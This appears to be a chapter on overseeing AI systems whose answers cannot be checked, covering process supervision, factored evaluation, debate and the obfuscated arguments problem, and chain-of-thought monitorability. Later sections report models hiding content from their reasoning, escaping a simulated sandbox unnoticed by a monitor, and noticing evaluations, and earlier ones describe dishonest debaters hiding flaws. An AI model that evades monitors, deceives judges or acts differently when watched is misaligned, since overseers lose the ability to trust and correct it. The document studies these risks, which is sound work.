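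A controller can miss the same problem in its own run. It might correctly recognize that each of ten proofs is flawed, then request an eleventh using the same approach. Its monitoring would be perfect, so only a measure that compares its approach with the alternatives, such as strategy regret, would show what went wrong.

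## Supervising strategies when the answer cannot be checked

Someone who asks an AI system whether to have laser eye surgery can't check the answer. The effects may take years to appear, and even then she won't know how she would have done with glasses. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* contrasts this kind of question with a game of Go, where anyone can count the territory at the end. Ought argued that when people can't check the result this way, they have to evaluate the process that produced the answer and the arguments for and against it.

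Suppose a system is right 85% of the time when it uses a sound strategy and 55% of the time when it uses a poor one, and it uses each half the time. An overseer who doesn't know which strategy it used should expect its answer to be right with 70% probability. Learning the strategy changes that to 85% or 55%. If she could check the answer, she would know whether it was right without knowing the strategy, so knowing the strategy is most useful when she can't.

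Checking each step is not enough. A system might accurately summarize 20 studies of the surgery but pick only studies paid for by clinics that sell it. An overseer who checked every summary would find nothing wrong, because the mistake was in choosing the studies.

### Supervising the process

Ought (2022) distinguishes two ways to supervise an AI system. Outcome supervision adjusts the parts of a system according to how well the whole performs. Process supervision evaluates each part by whether it does the right thing, given what people understand about the task. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and modules well, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

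Ought illustrates a process with the example of finding out whether iron supplements would help someone. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, discards any that have too high a risk of bias or aren't randomized trials, and combines the rest. If none are left, it relaxes the question and searches again. An overseer can judge this plan before the system produces an answer. The system can also decide how to divide the task, and people can then supervise that decision like any other step.

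Ought favors process supervision because it works on tasks such as long-range forecasting, where outcome data is scarce or nonexistent, and because it gives the system no outcome measure to game. But trust in a process usually depends partly on past outcomes. For example, archaeologists can date a stone tool by the layer of sediment around it because other evidence has supported that method. If nobody has tried a strategy on checkable problems, an overseer can judge it only by the argument in its favor.

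Ought also conceded that training a whole system on a single measure can almost always improve its score on that measure. Systems trained this way had already outperformed carefully structured ones in vision and language. Many real systems mix the two approaches. Ought's example is WebGPT, a question-answering system that searches the web in understandable steps but learns its search strategy from ratings of the final answers, so people don't supervise the strategy directly.

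### Finding the step that failed

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought used process supervision to improve programs that answer questions about research papers. A developer started with a simple division of the task, such as finding the relevant section of a paper and then extracting a description of the placebo. The developer then repeatedly ran the program on papers with known answers, looked at the record of each failure, and revised the program. If the program found the wrong section, the developer improved the search. If it found the right section but misread it, the developer divided the reading into smaller steps or gave the model more context.

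| Task | Accuracy of a less divided program | Accuracy after the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Evaluate whether participants followed the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These scores are for papers the developers had set aside for testing, so the improvements were not limited to the examples they had studied. But the developers had the correct answers throughout. The results show that a readable process helps people find and fix mistakes, but they don't show that people could have found those mistakes without an answer key. The developers also designed the divisions, and the model made only occasional choices, so it contributed little strategy of its own for people to supervise.

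Reppert and colleagues also cite a finding that when a language model answered every sub-question correctly, it still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. Checking only the steps would miss these errors. Later models may do better, but the way the answers are combined needs its own check.

### Evaluating a few contributions in depth

A long run may contain thousands of approaches, sub-questions and replies, too many for anyone to examine closely. Ought suggested evaluating a few of them in depth, by using the question tree to answer "What should the reward for contribution #1 be?" A model would then learn to predict the results from signals that are easier to collect, such as a quick rating by another worker.

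Suppose a run has 2,000 contributions and an in-depth evaluation takes 50 calls. Evaluating all of them in depth would take 100,000 calls. Evaluating 40 in depth and giving each of the 2,000 a one-call rating would take 4,000.

In the bathtub example, contribution #1 might be the suggestion to count the loose dimes in a jar. A quick rating might be low because the suggestion seems crude. An in-depth evaluation could compare the tree's answers with and without the suggestion, and show that it corrected the estimate from 882,000 to 540,000. With enough cases like this, the model might learn to give a higher reward to approaches that measure a quantity instead of assuming it, as the other approaches do.

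The overseer should pick the 40 contributions at random. If she evaluates only the ones that look suspicious, the model never learns about bad contributions that look good. Random selection also gives workers a reason to be careful with every contribution, provided the penalty for carelessness is large enough. With a 2% chance of an in-depth evaluation, the penalty must be more than 50 units to deter a worker who would save one unit of effort by being careless.

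Workers may still learn to produce whatever the easily obtained signals favor. New in-depth evaluations would reveal this, because the predicted rewards would drift from the actual ones. But the tree produces those evaluations, so the model will also learn to miss any kind of mistake the tree can't detect.

### Judges who see only a fragment

Ought's experiments in 2019 and 2020 tested whether people can evaluate answers correctly in small pieces. Participants divided the task itself until March 2019, then switched to dividing the evaluation of finished answers, which Ought calls *factored evaluation*. One reason for the switch was that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. Another was that the answers could come from any expert or model, regardless of how it worked. But this also means that people evaluate the argument for an answer and may learn nothing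 about the strategy behind it.

As Ought described the 2019 design, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who could read all of it proposed different answers, one honest and one meant to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each one. A new judge then had to decide, in the same way, which expert's answer to the question was honest. Nobody could lie about what the review said or where a quotation came from.

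Ought could not show that this worked reliably. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, and did not reach an answer. To limit the size of trees, Ought introduced a version in which the experts agree to explore a single path and concede everything else.

Ought had expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people played. Instead, many participants found tricks that suited the game's rules and album reviews but probably nothing else. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full time. In the meta-question strategy, from Paul Christiano and William Saunders, the judge always asks the experts how to choose between their answers, and then does what they recommend. But the dishonest expert answers this question too, so a judge who can't tell which answer is better now has to judge which procedure to trust.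 Ought thought the strategies it had collected were promising but that none was sufficient by itself.

In the next, simpler experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read a movie review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the combined estimate for any step was too low, the claim counted as false. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

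| What the judges evaluated | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

About half the claims were false, so rejecting every one would have scored about 51%. The method did better, but the figures are inflated because Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and did so separately for each row. With two other rules, accuracy in the last row fell to 59% and 55%. Ought said the results don't show whether adding subclaims helped.

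The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Under one of the rules, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political, its reception was politically charged, and the critic was excited to see it spread. None of them showed that the critic was glad about the politics, and the critic actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations from the review, and so had no way to point out the gap. An overseer of the eye-surgery review would have the same trouble, because the studies the system ignored don't appear in any of its summaries.

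### When the person dividing the problem may be dishonest

In these experiments, the person arguing for a claim also decided how to divide the argument, which a dishonest person can exploit. Barnes and Christiano studied debate, in which two AI systems or people defend different answers in front of a judge, who follows the disagreement down to a claim small enough to settle. In *Debate update* (2020), they report that a dishonest debater can often divide an argument so that it contains a fatal flaw neither side can locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

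For example, suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is a prime number. This is true if none of the 24 primes from 2 to 89 divides it, so the debater argues in 24 steps that 2 doesn't divide it, 3 doesn't divide it, and so on. One step is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. The opponent may have used a quick test that shows the number isn't prime without finding a factor. Such an opponent can only say that one of the steps must be wrong. A judge who has time to check only one step, chosen at random, has a 1 in 24 chance of finding the false one.

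Anyone could do all 24 divisions, but Barnes and Christiano's own example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater can also copy the opponent's reply and say that a long, sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, finds nothing wrong with the steps she checks, and hears one side insist that there is a flaw.

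Barnes and Christiano thought the problem went well beyond arguments about factors, which a judge might learn to distrust. They could construct dishonest arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no way to tell them from honest ones. The dishonest arguments don't reflect how the debater reached a conclusion, but a judge can't use that to identify them, because an honest expert who relied on intuition also has to construct a different argument for the judge.

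A question tree has the same weakness. If whoever divides the problem includes sub-questions that the workers can't answer reliably, the tree can give a wrong answer even though almost every step passes inspection. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short enough or because only many flaws together could make it fail.

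In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. A *prover* divides a claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose the estimator doesn't know which of the 24 steps is false and gives each a probability of 23/24, or about 96%. If the steps were independent, the whole argument would have only a 36% chance of being sound. Suppose also that the prover wins or loses the difference between the estimate and the truth. A prover who says that one estimate is too low gains 1/24 if the step is true and loses 23/24 if it is false. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is therefore gains, on average,

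(23/24)(1/24) − (1/24)(23/24) = 0.

The estimator can resist the argument without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. Their main assumption is that the honest argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. A correct 24-step proof is not stable, because lowering each step from 100% to 96% lowers the conclusion from 100% to 38%. An argument from three independent lines of evidence, any two of which are enough, is stable, because lowering each line to 96% leaves the conclusion above 99%.

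The proof also depends on a judge who is right about the smallest subclaims, and it doesn't show that training would produce debaters who play this well. Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that many important decisions have no justification short or robust enough to verify. If they are right, the new protocol doesn't help with those decisions. The protocol does give an overseer a reason to prefer strategies that approach a question in several independent ways.

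### Whether the system follows its stated strategy

A system could present an excellent plan and then not follow it. Suppose its answers are right 90% of the time when it follows an approved plan and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it follows approved plans only a quarter of the time, its answers after approval will be right 60% of the time, only slightly more often than if it never followed them.

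Researchers can test this by changing the plan and seeing whether the work changes too. If a system plans to estimate the number of dimes in a tub from a jar and answers 540,000, researchers could replace the plan with one that divides the tub's volume by a dime's. A system that follows its plan should now answer about 882,000. If it still answers 540,000, something other than the plan is determining the answer.

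Two of the 2025 experiments described earlier are relevant here. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals, many models made further mistakes, so those models were clearly using the written record. Models that reasoned before each answer did not make these mistakes. By contrast, Qu and colleagues could often stop a model's longest solutions early without making its answers less accurate.

Removing the written reasoning altogether shows which problems a model can solve without it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that help overseers catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems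 that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes.

When a model can solve a problem without writing anything, its written strategy may not be what produced the answer. Ought's workers had 15 minutes per workspace, so if the 40-minute figure applied to their tasks, a model could do all the work of a workspace without leaving a useful record of how. The questions and answers passed between workspaces would still be visible, which is a reason to put the plan and the work in separate workspaces. A worker that knows only its instruction can't follow a plan that nobody sent it, although it can still ignore the instruction.

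Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little such control. By December, AISI had found that recent models could leave specified content out of their reasoning more reliably than earlier ones, though they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The models were told to leave the content out, and AISI gave no figure for how often this happens in normal use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase this control, and that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

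Monitoring a system's actions instead of its writing also has limits. In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version lacked its usual safeguards and refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

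In 96% of runs in a separate test before its release, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, seeing one follow its plan in a test is weaker evidence that it will do so in real use.

Written plans can still be useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already described reading a model's reasoning as a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile safeguard. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. A model is more likely to need written reasoning for a long problem with many decisions about strategy than for one it can solve internally.

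Training might also strengthen the link between the reasoning and the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The reward improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it made ordinary models' reasoning more relevant to their final answers. However, reasoning can be informative about an answer without explaining where the answer came from. If a model wrote only "I will answer 540,000" and then gave that answer, its reasoning would predict the answer perfectly, but an overseer would learn nothing about its strategy.

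### Familiar strategies and better ones

Overseers may approve the wrong plans, even if the system follows them faithfully. Critics of process supervision can argue that people will reward familiar methods and reject better, unfamiliar ones. Someone who knew only the school method of multiplication might well have rejected Karatsuba's. Ought mentions MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level from outcomes alone, without human examples. A supervisor who approved only moves experts already understood might have held it back.

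Some indirect evidence supports the charge. Liang and colleagues found that the strategies that helped a model were often not the ones that appeared most in successful solutions, so an expert's sense of a good plan may not suit the system using it. Barnes and Christiano also observed that experts can be justifiably confident about far more questions than they can explain to a layperson in a reasonable time. A rule that accepts only explainable strategies would exclude some of the experts' best methods.

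However, people can check the results in these examples. Go has a final score, and anyone can verify Karatsuba's method with a line of algebra. When nobody can check the answer, an unfamiliar strategy may be brilliant or may only look good to the overseer, so some preference for methods with a track record is reasonable. The movie-review judges also erred in the other direction, rating even false claims as more likely true than not on average. Overseers may accept bad strategies that sound plausible as often as they reject good ones that sound strange.

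The best response to an unfamiliar strategy is usually to test it on problems with known answers. If a familiar strategy is right 70% of the time, and an unfamiliar one is equally likely to be right 90% or 40% of the time, an overseer who tests the unfamiliar one and then uses the better of the two can expect to be right 80% of the time. An overseer who always rejects unfamiliar strategies can expect to be right only 70% of the time.

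This works only if the test problems resemble the real ones. A method for reviewing medical evidence might do well on questions that large trials have settled but badly on questions with only a few weak studies, where people most need help. Researchers could measure overseers' bias toward familiar strategies by showing them pairs of strategies with known success rates and counting how often they choose the familiar one when it is worse.
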